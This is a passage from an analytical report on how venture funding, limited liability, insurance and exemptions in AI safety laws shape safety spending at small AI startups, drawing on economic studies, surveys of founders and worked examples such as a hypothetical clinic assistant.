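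Results also vary widely between funds. Among funds started in 2017, the top tenth had reached at least 4.08 times the money paid in, the top quarter at least 2.53 times, and the median fund 1.89 times, according to Carta data reported in Crowdfund Insider's *Venture Capital Fund Performance Analysis Reveals Industry Remains Top-Heavy* (2026). Carta's threshold for the top tenth had been 3.52 times one quarter earlier. Carta's *Q4 2025 VC Fund Performance* attributes the best results to one or two exceptional companies, whose gains easily outweigh trouble elsewhere in the fund.

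Most of these gains exist only on paper. AngelList, a platform that hosts mostly small and new funds, calculated that a dollar put into each of its funds would have been worth $2.08 on average by the end of 2025, but would have paid out only 19 cents in cash. Until a company is sold or listed, its value on the fund's books depends heavily on the price of its latest funding round. Managers therefore have better results to show when raising their next fund if their companies grow quickly and raise money at higher prices. A four-week safety delay or an accident that makes the news can make both harder.

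### What founders receive

A founder has one company, while a fund invests in twenty or more. *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship* (Hall and Woodward, 2010) found that almost three-quarters of founders with venture backing received nothing when their company was sold, went public or closed. The average was still $5.8 million because a few founders received more than $1 billion.

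Azevedo and colleagues estimate that 84% of founders receive nothing. In 74% of cases, no founder of the company got anything, because it had failed or the investors took all the proceeds. In the other 26%, each founder had a 38% chance of having left without a payout, so only about 16% of all founders received something (0.26 × 0.62). The 38% is uncertain because the researchers assumed that founders missing from a company's stock-market filings had earned nothing, yet most of Facebook's founders left before it went public and still became rich. The 74% doesn't depend on this assumption and is close to the older estimate.

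Even among founders who received any money, the amounts varied widely. The median was $5.6 million and the average was $45.6 million. The top 2% of all founders received 80% of the money.

Azevedo and colleagues also calculated how much salary a person would give up for a founder's chance of a payout. Someone indifferent to risk would accept a pay cut of about $460,000 a year after tax, but someone moderately averse to risk would accept at most about $60,000. Institutions that spread their money over hundreds of companies can be almost indifferent to risk, while a founder whose savings and career depend on one company has reason to be averse to it.

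In a 2008 draft paper, Hall and Woodward concluded that startups attract people who mind risk less, have more savings, prefer running a business to having a job, or are optimistic about their product. If optimism is the main reason people become founders, investors who want a bold plan may not have to push them very hard.

### How investors influence the company

Investors' strongest influence often comes from money they haven't yet provided. Broughman and Wansley explain that each round normally gives a startup enough cash for twelve to twenty-four months, and that the startup and its investors agree on milestones to reach before the next round. An existing investor who then declines to put in more money also makes new investors suspicious. An investor can therefore pressure a founder without a board majority.

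Milestones can make a short delay very expensive. Suppose the clinic assistant's investors expect 200 clinics to be using it by the end of March, but extra safety tests push 40 contracts into April. The company loses almost no revenue, but it has only 160 clinics when it asks for more money, and may have to sell shares at a lower price or run out of cash. Investors could also demand safety work by making a successful outside test a milestone.

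Many early investors may not know enough about a company to ask for such a test. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) found that as trying out a business idea became cheaper, investors began giving a little money and limited oversight to more startups, which they were also more likely to abandon. The startups studied predate the current AI boom, but building a product on a rented model is an especially cheap way to try an idea. An investor with small stakes in fifty such companies can't examine each one's safeguards closely.

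Investors' formal power over founders has also declined. Data cited by Broughman and Wansley show that venture investors controlled 37.3% of startup boards after the Series A round in 2002 and 10.1% in 2017. In the mid-1990s, about 40% of founding chief executives were replaced within forty months. Among companies that first raised venture money between 2004 and 2014, only about 15% had replaced the founder with an outsider after four years. With less control, investors find it harder to force a founder to rush or to stop one who is already rushing.

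Growth targets can still have a strong effect. Parker Conrad, who ran the insurance startup Zenefits, recalled that when he told an investor on the board that the company planned to hire 20 salespeople by the end of 2014, the investor said the target should be five times higher. Zenefits knowingly let people without licences sell insurance, even in Washington state, where that is a felony. Conrad also wrote software that helped employees skip compulsory training. The investor had not asked for any of this, and a company can license 100 salespeople. But licensing takes time, and hiring five times as many people leaves less time to license each one.

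Some investors openly recommend cutting corners. Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder turned venture investor, advises startups in fast-moving markets to put speed before efficiency, a strategy he calls "blitzscaling". A startup might, for example, spend less on security or wait until things break before setting up quality checks. He also advises postponing problems that won't threaten the company's survival soon. Hoffman says that at PayPal, he and his colleagues absorbed the cost of credit card fraud and put off dealing with illegal transactions until there were more of them.

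Hoffman does set limits on this advice. He says founders should be embarrassed by their first product, but not ashamed of it or indicted over it, and he accepts that synthetic biology needs tighter control of risks. The advice works best for faults that a company can notice and fix at its own expense, as PayPal did with fraud. It is much less suited to the clinic assistant, because correcting a dangerous dose in the next version doesn't help a patient who has already taken it.

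### The argument that investors push founders towards risk

Broughman and Wansley argue that venture investors usually want more risk than founders do and have to persuade founders to take it. This contradicts how most scholars of venture capital have described investors since the 1990s, as monitors who use their board seats and the threat of withholding money to stop founders from being lazy, spending the company's money on themselves or gambling too much.

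Broughman and Wansley's argument begins with the preferred shares that investors buy. In their main example, these shares let investors recover their money first and then take a percentage of whatever is left. They imagine a startup that raises $20 million and can follow a cautious plan or a risky one, each with four equally likely outcomes. The table shows what the company would be worth in each outcome and how much would remain for the founder and investors to divide after the investors recovered their $20 million.

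| Outcome | Cautious plan: company's value | Cautious plan: remainder | Risky plan: company's value | Risky plan: remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $25 million | $5 million | $50 million | $30 million |
| 3 | $20 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 4 | $75 million | $55 million | $150 million | $130 million |
| Average | $33 million | $15 million | $50 million | $40 million |

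The founder in Broughman and Wansley's model dislikes risk, with satisfaction measured by the square root of the money received, so four times as much money brings only twice as much satisfaction. If the investors hold ordinary shares, the founder gets something from every outcome of the cautious plan and slightly prefers it, with a score of 4.35 against 4.21 for the risky plan. If the investors hold preferred shares, the founder gets nothing in the cautious plan's two worst outcomes. Its score falls to 2.41, and the founder prefers the risky plan, which scores 3.85.

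Preferred shares encourage the founder to take the risk but don't make it easier to bear. Broughman and Wansley argue that investors therefore offer founders an unwritten bargain. Founders who pursue the bold plan can sell some of their shares early, stay in charge if the company struggles, and expect help finding another job if it fails. In the model, an early sale worth $2 million leaves the founder's average payout at $30 million but reduces the amount the founder would give up to avoid the uncertainty, from $17.25 million to $14.79 million. One Silicon Valley lawyer estimated that half of Series A and B deals let founders sell some shares.

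The software company Good Technology provides a real example of investors holding out for a larger win. In March 2015 it received an offer of $825 million, which its board turned down because the directors expected a stock-market listing to value the company at more than $1 billion. When sales disappointed, one investor on the board still refused to sell for less than $1.5 billion. The company ran short of cash and in September sold for $425 million, of which ordinary shareholders received $40 million. They sued, and a judge found evidence that the directors' financial interests had made them too willing to gamble. The parties settled for $52 million before trial.

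The model shows that investors could push a cautious founder towards risk, but not how often they do. Broughman and Wansley acknowledge that different numbers could give different results. They note that another common type of preferred share, which makes investors choose between recovering their money and taking a percentage, can discourage risk at some prices. They could not observe what investors tell founders in private, so they relied on public advice and on companies whose behaviour had become known. Some of the changes they describe have other possible causes, such as investors promising founders job security to win deals with the best startups.

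The risky plan is also worth $17 million more on average than the cautious one. If nobody outside the company gets hurt, an investor who persuades a nervous founder to choose it has done something useful. Cautious founders might otherwise pass up valuable medicines or software because they can't risk failing.

This argument is in some tension with the claim that founders are overconfident. Broughman and Wansley describe founders who see the danger to their own finances and hesitate, while an overconfident founder doesn't see it. The same founder might worry about losing their savings and still underestimate the chance that the product hurts a patient. But if founders are already too bold, investors' pressure explains less of their behaviour.

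### Commercial risk and accidents

Investors can like commercial risk without liking accidents. They accept a high chance of failure because the same plan offers a small chance of an enormous gain. They gain nothing from a leak of patients' records, but they might value the time and money a company saves by not guarding against one.

Sometimes the two kinds of risk are hard to separate. Uber and Airbnb entered markets where local rules prohibited or restricted their services, hoping to become so popular that governments would change the rules. Many governments did, and after their first day on the stock market Uber was worth about $76 billion and Airbnb about $101 billion. Aereo, which let people watch broadcast television online, tried something similar and went bankrupt within months of losing in the Supreme Court. An AI startup that sold medical advice before regulators had decided whether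 it was legal would be making the same kind of bet, and patients would share the risk but not the profit if the rule it ignored was there to protect them.

In most cases the company isn't planning to break any rules, and the investors have to decide whether a precaution is worth its cost. Suppose a fund's shares in the clinic assistant will be worth $1,000 million if the company succeeds and nothing if it fails. The chance of success is 5%. A successful company then has a 20% chance of an accident that destroys it. The fund's stake is worth

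*0.05 × 0.80 × $1,000 million = $40 million*

A safety programme would cost the fund $2 million. It would also delay the launch, which cuts the chance of success to 4.5% because a rival might win the customers first. If the programme halves the risk of an accident, the stake is worth

*0.045 × 0.90 × $1,000 million − $2 million = $38.5 million*

The fund refuses because it would lose $1.5 million on average. If the programme removes the risk altogether, the stake is worth $43 million and the fund agrees. The table shows two other versions of the programme.

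| Choice | Chance of success | Chance of an accident after success | Value of the stake after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 5% | 20% | $40.0 million |
| Halves the risk, delays the launch | 4.5% | 10% | $38.5 million |
| Removes the risk, delays the launch | 4.5% | 0% | $43.0 million |
| Halves the risk without delay | 5% | 10% | $43.0 million |
| Halves the risk, starts only after success | 5% | 10% | $44.9 million |

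The delay takes $4 million off the value of the stake, twice what the programme costs. Halving the accident risk would be enough for the fund to pay for the programme if there were no delay, but with the delay the programme must bring the risk below about 6.7%. Investors will therefore probably accept precautions that a company can take while it keeps selling, such as monitoring, more readily than tests that delay a launch.

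The fund does best by waiting to spend on safety until it knows whether the company will succeed. Before then, halving the accident risk adds only $5 million to the value of the fund's stake, because the company will probably fail anyway. Once the company has succeeded, the same improvement adds $100 million. Investors who seem indifferent to safety at a seed-stage company may therefore be willing to spend heavily on it at a successful one.

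Waiting works less well for the people who use the product. The example assumes that accidents happen only after success, but a startup can harm patients in its first year. Some safeguards are also difficult to add later, such as removing dangerous material from a model's training data. And most startups never become winners, so a company might run for years and close without its investors ever having much reason to pay for precautions.

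The fund's calculation also leaves out harm to others that the company doesn't pay for through lost sales or damages. If the accident in the example caused more than about $273 million of such harm, the programme that halves the risk would be worth having even though the fund refuses to pay for it.

Owning many companies further weakens a fund's incentive to support safety spending. A fund with twenty holdings can absorb an accident at one of them like any other failure. It has more to fear from an accident that turns customers or regulators against AI products in general, particularly now that AI companies receive most of the venture money in America. But each fund would bear the cost of precautions at its own company and share the benefit of avoiding such an accident with every other investor in AI.

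### Whether venture-backed companies do more harm

Broughman and Wansley support their argument with well-known scandals, none of them at AI startups. At Uber, directors from venture firms tolerated the company's spying on regulators and its neglect of credible sexual harassment complaints. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, took billions of dollars from its customers. Its founder admitted on television that he had spent no time or effort managing the exchange's risks.

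Not all of these scandals involve investors pushing for risk. The venture firms that backed FTX did not take board seats, so the problem there seems to have been a lack of oversight. Giving investors more control might have helped at FTX, but it could make things worse at a company whose investors were demanding faster growth.

The cases also can't show whether venture-backed companies do more harm than others. Broughman and Wansley chose companies already known for misconduct and did not compare them with similar companies funded in other ways. They also note that more than 1,200 private venture-backed companies were worth over $1 billion at the time, so a handful of scandals might be normal for any group of companies that large.

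A fair test would compare companies of similar size in the same business, such as insurance brokers with and without venture backing, and count their licence violations or customer complaints. It would also have to account for venture investors choosing ambitious companies, which might have taken the same risks with a bank loan. The venture-backed companies could even do better. Research cited by Broughman and Wansley found that venture-backed startups adopt more professional ways of hiring and paying managers, and a better-run company might have fewer accidents.

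## When the harm is larger than the company can pay for

A well-run company with patient investors can still spend too little on safety if an accident would cause far more harm than the company could pay for. A court can order it to pay any amount, but it can't pay more than it has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of somebody with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person has no more reason to prevent the accident than if it would cause only $30,000 of harm, because they would lose $30,000 either way.

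### How the limit changes the decision

A company that had to pay for all the harm would minimise the same total as society: spending on precaution plus expected harm, or *x + p(x) · H*. If it can pay only a smaller amount, *y*, it minimises

*x + p(x) · y*

The company stops spending on safety when one more dollar would reduce its own expected loss by only a dollar. At that point, the same dollar would still prevent *H/y* dollars of expected harm, where *H* is the harm and *y* is the most the company can pay. If the harm is forty times what the company can pay, the company turns down precautions that would prevent up to $40 of expected harm for every dollar spent.

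Suppose a developer is about to release a model with a 1% chance of causing $2 billion of harm to the public. A safety step costing $7 million, including the cost of delay, would cut that chance to 0.2%. Expected harm would fall from $20 million to $4 million, a $16 million benefit to society that is more than twice the cost. But if the company can pay at most $50 million, its own expected loss would fall only from $0.5 million to $0.1 million. It would be spending $7 million to save $0.4 million, so it declines.

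| Most the company can pay | Expected loss avoided | Gain or loss after the $7 million cost |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $0.4 million | −$6.6 million |
| $500 million | $4.0 million | −$3.0 million |
| $875 million | $7.0 million | $0 |
| $2,000 million | $16.0 million | +$9.0 million |

The $50 million company would still take any step that achieved the same reduction for less than $400,000. Limited assets therefore rule out expensive precautions but still leave the company some reason to be careful.

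The limit also affects whether a company releases the model at all. Releasing it with the safety step costs society $7 million for the step and $4 million in expected harm, so the release is worthwhile only if its benefits exceed $11 million. The company skips the step and expects to pay $500,000, so it would release the model for a profit of $600,000 before that payment. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

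The legal rule makes some difference. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell found that some companies would therefore take care under negligence but not under strict liability. If the law required the $7 million step, taking it would remove a 1% chance of losing everything the company could pay. The step would then be worth taking for any company able to pay more than $700 million, compared with $875 million under strict liability. It would not be worth taking for a company with $50 million under either rule.

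Such a company also has little reason to buy insurance. Without the safety step, a fair premium for full cover would be $20 million, while the company itself expects to lose only $0.5 million. Most of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

Trout objects that this model includes only the money a company has now and leaves out future profits and anything else its leaders care about. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. The objection is partly right for startups too, because founders who cause a disaster lose a company that may be worth much more than its bank balance. But a startup that has just raised the median Series A is worth about $83 million. Even if its owners count all of that as their loss, the safety step saves them less than $0.7 million.

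Trout also reports a complication that the economist Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990. The money that a company heading for bankruptcy spends on precautions would otherwise have gone to its victims, so the victims in effect pay part of the cost. This hardly matters for rare disasters. In the example, it lowers the company's cost for the $7 million step by about $14,000.

### Evidence from polluting industries

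In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of a pesticide called Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company that two former Allied employees owned and ran. Allied was to supply the raw materials and buy the finished pesticide. Kepone dust covered the plant's floor, and its fumes occasionally stopped traffic in the neighbourhood. According to *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999), the American environmental regulator fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was by then worth $32 and never paid.

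One case can't show how often companies move dangerous work into small firms, or whether they do it to avoid paying victims. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) looked for a wider pattern, using regressions to study how many small firms entered American industries between 1967 and 1980, when liability law was changing. They focused on hazards such as workplace chemicals, which can cause disease many years after exposure, giving a company time to move the work elsewhere before anyone sues. They linked the legal changes to substantial changes in the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors.

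Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, read the result as strong evidence that companies were reorganising to escape claims. But they noted that Ringleb and Wiggins did not report how many of the small firms were subsidiaries of larger ones. This matters because a subsidiary may have been set up to protect its parent from claims, while an independent firm may simply have seen a business opportunity.

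Later evidence on pollution is less clear about whether the number of small firms grew. Alberini and Austin (2002) compared chemical spills across American states between 1987 and 1995, as the number of states with strict liability for contaminated sites rose from 27 to 40. The states with the worst spills were more likely to adopt strict liability, so a simple comparison would have made the law look useless or harmful. After allowing for this, they found that strict liability reduced both the frequency and the severity of spills. In states with the law, however, smaller firms were associated with more spills. This may be because they had taken on riskier work, and not necessarily because there were more of them.

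The Supreme Court's 1998 ruling in *United States v. Bestfoods* allowed a more direct test. Before the ruling, some federal courts had made parent companies pay to clean up a bankrupt subsidiary's pollution if the parent controlled the subsidiary or could have. The Supreme Court limited this liability to parents that directly operated the polluting plant. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in regions where the ruling gave parents new protection with plants in regions where courts had already applied a narrow rule.

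Their sample had 6,953 parent companies, with an average of 2.8 plants each. They compared plants owned by the same parent and plants using the same chemicals, so changes in one company's fortunes or in demand for one chemical could not easily explain a difference in pollution. Over the next five years, plants in the newly protected group released 5% to 9% more toxic pollution into the ground than the others.

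The plants cut back by 15% to 17% on changes to equipment and production processes that reduce pollution, but not on cheaper measures such as better record-keeping. Akey and Appel found no clear change in output or employment, so the plants were not simply producing more. The rise in pollution was concentrated in the subsidiaries least able to pay their debts, as Shavell's argument implies, and in companies whose executives earned more when the share price was volatile. That incentive is similar to a venture fund manager's share of profits.

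This is good evidence that owners take less care when somebody else will pay for the damage, although it comes from established industrial companies and everyday pollution. Who pays might matter less for a rare AI disaster, because managers may ignore the risk either way. But the effect could also be larger at startups, because the ruling changed only part of what parent companies owed, while a startup's investors normally owe nothing beyond their investment.

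Hansmann and Kraakman proposed making shareholders pay for harm that exceeds a company's assets, each in proportion to their stake. In the earlier example, $1,950 million of the harm would remain after the company had paid $50 million. A fund that owned 14% of the company would owe $273 million, nearly three times the size of a $100 million fund. Investors facing that bill would probably ask many more questions about safety, but they might also stop backing risky companies that were worth having.

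### Who pays when a startup uses another company's model

If the clinic assistant gives a patient a dangerous dose, the patient could try to sue the clinic, the startup or the company that trained the model. The business that offers the chatbot to the public is one obvious target. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave the passenger wrong information about refunds.

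Suppliers can face claims too. After a 14-year-old boy killed himself, his mother sued Character Technologies, the startup behind a chatbot he had used heavily, and Google, which she said had contributed technology to the chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her to pursue the claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided how to divide the blame.

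Victims have good reason to seek compensation from others besides the startup. Suppose the clinic assistant company has $19 million in the bank and a $5 million insurance policy. The harms in the table are invented.

| Harm | Size | Share the startup could pay |
|---|---|---|
| One patient seriously injured | $3 million | 100% |
| The same wrong dose given at 200 clinics | $60 million | 40% |
| A cyberattack that shuts down a power grid | $2,000 million | 1% |

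In the second case, the policy might pay only once, even if fifty patients sued, because insurers often limit what they pay for a single error. The calculation for the third case omits the policy because, according to Trout, existing policies almost certainly exclude failures of critical infrastructure. He adds that insurers have also begun to exclude some smaller AI losses.

The startup can also pay for less of the harm as it spends its cash. A year after the funding round it might have $6.5 million left, and its share of the $60 million harm would drop to 19%. The product could be more dangerous by then, because more clinics use it. If the company has borrowed against its assets, the lender collects first and patients share what remains with the other creditors.

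How much the patients recover from the other defendants depends on how the law divides responsibility. Suppose patients suffer $10 million of harm, and a court assigns 60% of the blame to the startup, 30% to the model provider and 10% to the clinic. The startup has only $2 million left. Under several liability, each defendant pays no more than its share, so the patients receive $2 million from the startup, $3 million from the provider and $1 million from the clinic. They lose the other $4 million. Under joint and several liability, they can collect that $4 million from the provider or the clinic.

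Joint liability therefore gives the provider a reason to check which companies use its model and how. Shavell thought that extending liability this way could reduce risk if the additional party had its own assets and could control what the injurer did. A model provider has some control because it can monitor use or cut off a reckless customer, but it has much less control over a model that anyone can download and modify. Liability might also lead the provider to refuse to serve small medical startups, including careful ones.

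The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz prefers several liability. Its paper *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* also recommends that courts presume the user is responsible for what a system produces on request, unless the developer is clearly at fault. The firm argues that startups benefit most from several liability because they are least able to absorb judgments for harm they only partly caused. That is true of a solvent startup whose partner has gone bankrupt, but in the clinic example several liability saves the provider or the clinic $4 million at the patients' expense and saves the startup nothing.

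### Making other AI companies cover the rest

Very large harms could cost more than even the provider could pay. In mid-2025 Trout asked which AI companies could survive a $20 billion bill, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, but many startups, probably including Anthropic, could not. Anthropic has since raised far more than $20 billion. But Friedman (2025) points out in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, far more than any AI company could pay if its model helped somebody cause a similar pandemic.

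Friedman proposes that when one of the leading AI companies causes a catastrophe it cannot pay for, the others should pay the rest. He bases the idea on the American funds through which insurers must pay a failed competitor's claims. Riskier companies would pay larger shares, under a formula that might use their computing power, the size of their models and their revenue from AI.

If the developer in the $7 million example belonged to such a scheme, its own incentives would not change, because it could still lose only $50 million. But the other members would be responsible for the remaining $1,950 million. The safety step would reduce their expected bill by $15.6 million, so together they would gain by insisting on it, or by paying for it themselves.

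The members might find it hard to act together. If ten of them shared the bill equally, each would save $1.56 million, so no single member would pay $7 million for the step. They would have to agree on common rules or inspections. Friedman expects them to do so and suggests an exemption from competition law to make it easier.

A company might also take less care if it knew that its rivals would help pay for the harm it caused. Friedman's main safeguard is to make the rivals pay only after the company responsible has exhausted its own assets. He would allow exceptions, since bankrupting a laboratory could interrupt valuable safety research or let a less careful buyer acquire its technology. He also accepts that the scheme would achieve little if courts rarely found AI companies liable.

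Dividing the bill according to revenue or computing power could also weaken the scheme. Both are easy to measure, but they are poor indicators of how careful a company is. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, describes a similar fault in the fees that American nuclear plants paid for government cover. The fees depended on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could not reduce them by running the plant more safely.

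The proposal would directly change little for small developers because it covers leading AI companies. It would not pay patients injured by a clinic startup that had gone bankrupt. If a court also held the model provider liable and the provider could not pay, the scheme would cover the provider's debt. Adding thousands of small companies to the scheme would close the gap, but the members could hardly monitor them all. Compulsory insurance, which has had some success with Texas oil drillers, may suit small companies better.

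### Safety laws that exempt small developers

When a company has too little money for lawsuits to influence it, a government can require precautions directly. Shavell included safety regulation among his remedies but warned that its effectiveness is limited by what the regulator knows. However, recent laws on catastrophic AI risks place most duties on large developers.

| Rule | Main threshold | Treatment of smaller developers |
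|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 | Models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | Developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less have fewer duties |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 | More than $500 million in annual revenue, under amendments agreed at signing | Exempt from the main duties |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models from August 2025 | Strictest duties normally start above 10^25 operations | No general exemption based on revenue |
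| EU code of practice for these models, July 2025 (voluntary) | Same as the AI Act | Simpler ways to comply for small and medium-sized companies |

Under the California law, any developer above the computing threshold must publish certain information about a new model and report serious safety incidents. Only developers that also exceed the revenue threshold must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's legislature originally passed a different test, based on whether a developer had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. The EU generally counts a company as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 staff and no more than €50 million in annual turnover.

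Most application developers fall outside these rules because they don't train such models. Under European Commission guidelines, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model normally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. The clinic assistant's developers would still have to follow privacy and medical rules, and patients could sue them for negligence.

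Andreessen Horowitz argues for sparing small companies from audits, impact assessments and compulsory disclosures, which take money and staff time that large companies have and startups lack. Audits costing $500,000 a year would take 17% of a median seed round but only 0.1% of a large company's $500 million revenue. The firm warns that heavy legal costs could leave the market to a few incumbents. It would rather have the authorities punish harmful uses of AI than regulate how companies develop it.

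The firm invests in the startups that would save this money, so it has an interest in the outcome. It argues that its funds last ten to twenty years and would suffer if unsafe products turned the public against AI. That is a reason to care about the whole industry's reputation, but much less of a reason to want expensive precautions at each company it owns. The firm also proposes caps on damages and a deadline for claims after a product's release. A cap above what a startup could pay would not change its incentive to prevent harm, and a lower cap would weaken that incentive further.

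The cost argument is still serious, because making every company prove that it could pay for its worst possible accident would be excessive. In Shavell's example, a chemical plant might cause several million dollars of damage, but an accident is so unlikely that the expected harm is about $100,000. Requiring the owner to have $2 million would exclude people who could easily pay for the expected harm and might run the plant safely.

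But a company's size does not limit the damage it can do. Life Sciences was tiny, but its pesticide still reached the James River. California's law defines a catastrophe as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A developer with $100 million could pay at most a tenth of that $1 billion, but it would not have to publish a safety plan if its revenue was low. Even a startup that had raised billions from investors could be exempt if it had nothing to sell yet.

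Computing thresholds track the hazard more closely than revenue does, but Friedman warns that fixed technical limits can become outdated when smaller models gain dangerous abilities. California's law provides for an annual review of its definitions, but the review helps only if legislators act on its recommendations.

Duties could instead depend on what a product can do and who might get hurt. A ten-person company that summarises meetings could then avoid most of the paperwork required of a company the same size that trains a model to design viruses. But somebody has to test a model to find out what it can do, and a small developer may not know that its model needs testing.

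## What small AI developers do about safety

Small AI developers rarely publish what they spend on safety. Researchers have instead asked founders about their policies, checked what companies disclose, and posed as distressed teenagers to see how chatbots reply. These methods give some idea of which precautions startups take, but they can't easily show whether startups take too few.

### Written principles and costly steps

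Bessen, Impink and Seamans contacted 3,790 AI startups between January and March 2021 for *Ethical AI Development* (2022) and received 225 responses, a rate of 6%. The companies were about four years old and had 36 employees on average, although almost half had fewer than eleven. Nearly 80% of the responses came from the United States, Canada and Europe.

The researchers asked whether each startup had ethical principles for AI and whether following them had ever led to a costly decision. The table shows the results for the 160 startups in their main analysis.

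| What the startup had done | Share of startups |
|---|---|
| Adopted AI principles | 58% |
| Turned down business because of them | 23% |
| Stopped using some training data because of them | 21% |
| Dismissed an employee because of them | 7% |
| Considered diversity when choosing training data | 46% |
| Sought expert advice | 35% |
| Trained staff to recognise unconscious bias | 27% |

More than half of the startups with principles, or at least 29% of all the startups in the analysis, had turned down business, dropped data or fired someone because of those principles. The other startups with principles may have ignored them, or may never have met a customer they needed to refuse. Bessen and colleagues acknowledge that the startups might have made some of these decisions anyway.

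Startups that shared data with a technology firm, such as a large cloud provider, were 23 percentage points more likely to have principles and 23 points more likely to have turned down business because of them. Startups with experience of the European Union's privacy law were 24 points more likely to have principles and 18 points more likely to have dropped data. Large firms may teach their partners better habits, but they may also prefer partners that already have them.

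The evidence on investors is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary lists earlier funding from institutional investors, such as venture funds, among the factors that made principles more likely. But on its own, such funding was associated with a 25-point lower chance of having principles. Only among startups that had raised money by the end of 2019 was it associated with a higher chance, by about 31 points. Even startups with both early and institutional funding were about 16 points less likely to have principles than startups with neither. The summary of the later conference version, *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans, 2022), doesn't mention investor funding as a predictor.

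The low response rate could make startups look more careful than they are, because founders who care about ethics have more reason to answer a survey about it. If 58% of those who answered had principles but only 30% of the rest did, the figure for the whole group would be about 32%. The researchers adjusted for the age and location of the companies, but they could not adjust for how much the founders cared.

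The survey also took place almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its questions were mostly about bias and data. Problems with either can cause harm. For example, a medical product trained mainly on men's records may serve women badly. But the clinic assistant's founders could have chosen their data carefully, trained everyone to recognise bias, and still released a product that recommends dangerous doses.

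### Costly steps and later funding

*The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development* (Impink, 2024) reports similar results from a larger set of responses. Of the 4,593 startups surveyed, 376 (8%) answered, and 59% of those had AI principles. Startups with principles were no more likely to raise money from venture funds later, but startups that had taken practical steps, such as dropping data, turning down business or hiring programmers from minorities, tended to raise more.

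The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *start ups and ai ethics the need to walk the talk* reports that this research found little connection with funding for startups that had taken only one step, but a significant one for those that had taken three or more. The connection also appeared stronger for startups using more complex systems, such as neural networks.

The researchers explain the difference in terms of signals. Any startup can easily copy another company's principles from its website, so investors learn almost nothing from them. Dropping useful data or hiring an expert costs money, and a startup that doesn't take ethics seriously is less likely to do either. Investors may therefore treat costly steps as evidence of a well-run company.

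But costly steps and funding would also be correlated if successful startups found both easier. In the invented example below, 50 startups have strong sales and 50 have weak sales. Investors ignore ethics and fund 60% of the strong group and 20% of the weak group.

| Startups | Took three or more steps | Of these, raised money | Took fewer steps | Of these, raised money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 with strong sales | 30 | 18 | 20 | 12 |
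| 50 with weak sales | 10 | 2 | 40 | 8 |
| All 100 | 40 | 20 (50%) | 60 | 20 (33%) |

Half of the startups that took several steps raised money, compared with a third of the others, even though the steps made no difference to any investor. The comparison adjusted for some differences between companies, such as location and whether a founder had a business degree, but strong sales or a talented team would be harder to measure.

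Causation could also run the other way. A founder who expects to close a funding round next month can afford to turn down an unpleasant customer. Growing companies also hire more people, so they are more likely to have hired a programmer from a minority group.

Even if investors reward these steps, they might not reward safety tests. An investor can see whom a startup has hired, but may not be able to tell a thorough test of a medical chatbot from a superficial one. Unlike hiring a more diverse team, testing can also hurt the investor by delaying the launch.

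### What founders say about investors and rigour

Winecoff and Watkins interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 early-stage American AI startups for *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Many cared about careful scientific work but struggled to interest investors and customers in it. Two founders recalled presenting the science behind their products to investors, who dismissed it as a "science project" or a "high school project".

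One entrepreneur said that outsiders expected accuracy of at least 90%, however it was measured. If a model fell short when the right answer had to be among its first three guesses, the company could count the first five instead, which would raise the score without changing the product. Another founder had trained a model on varied, realistic data so that it would work for more people, but its scores looked worse than those of competitors who had used simpler data.

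These accounts suggest that investors can weaken safety without wanting more risk. If investors can't tell a careful test from a flattering one, a startup gains little by paying for the careful one. The clinic assistant's founders might spend $100,000 on tests with doctors, find an embarrassing error rate, and then lose a funding round to a rival that had tested only easy questions.

Some founders avoided venture money because they feared this kind of pressure. One recalled that investors in an earlier startup wanted publicity so they could raise the next round at a higher valuation and impress their own limited partners, when the business needed to grow slowly. Five of the entrepreneurs mentioned crowdfunding, in which many people each invest a small amount and have little control over the company. Another founder, who had refused requests from clients, looked for investors who would accept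 losing some sales on principle.

Most of these founders don't fit the claim's description of a reckless founder, although people rarely describe themselves as reckless in interviews. There was at least one sign of overprecision. A chief technology officer had decided that simple methods wouldn't be accurate enough for the company's product before collecting any data, and he had no expertise in the more complex method he preferred.

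Most of the founders supported privacy law, but nearly all those who discussed the US Food and Drug Administration's approval process for medical AI found it slow or expensive. Some looked for loopholes or legal grey areas. One company gave up a product that its founder thought could save lives, partly because of the cost of getting approval. Some founders knew that AI can reproduce racial bias but thought race was irrelevant to their own models.

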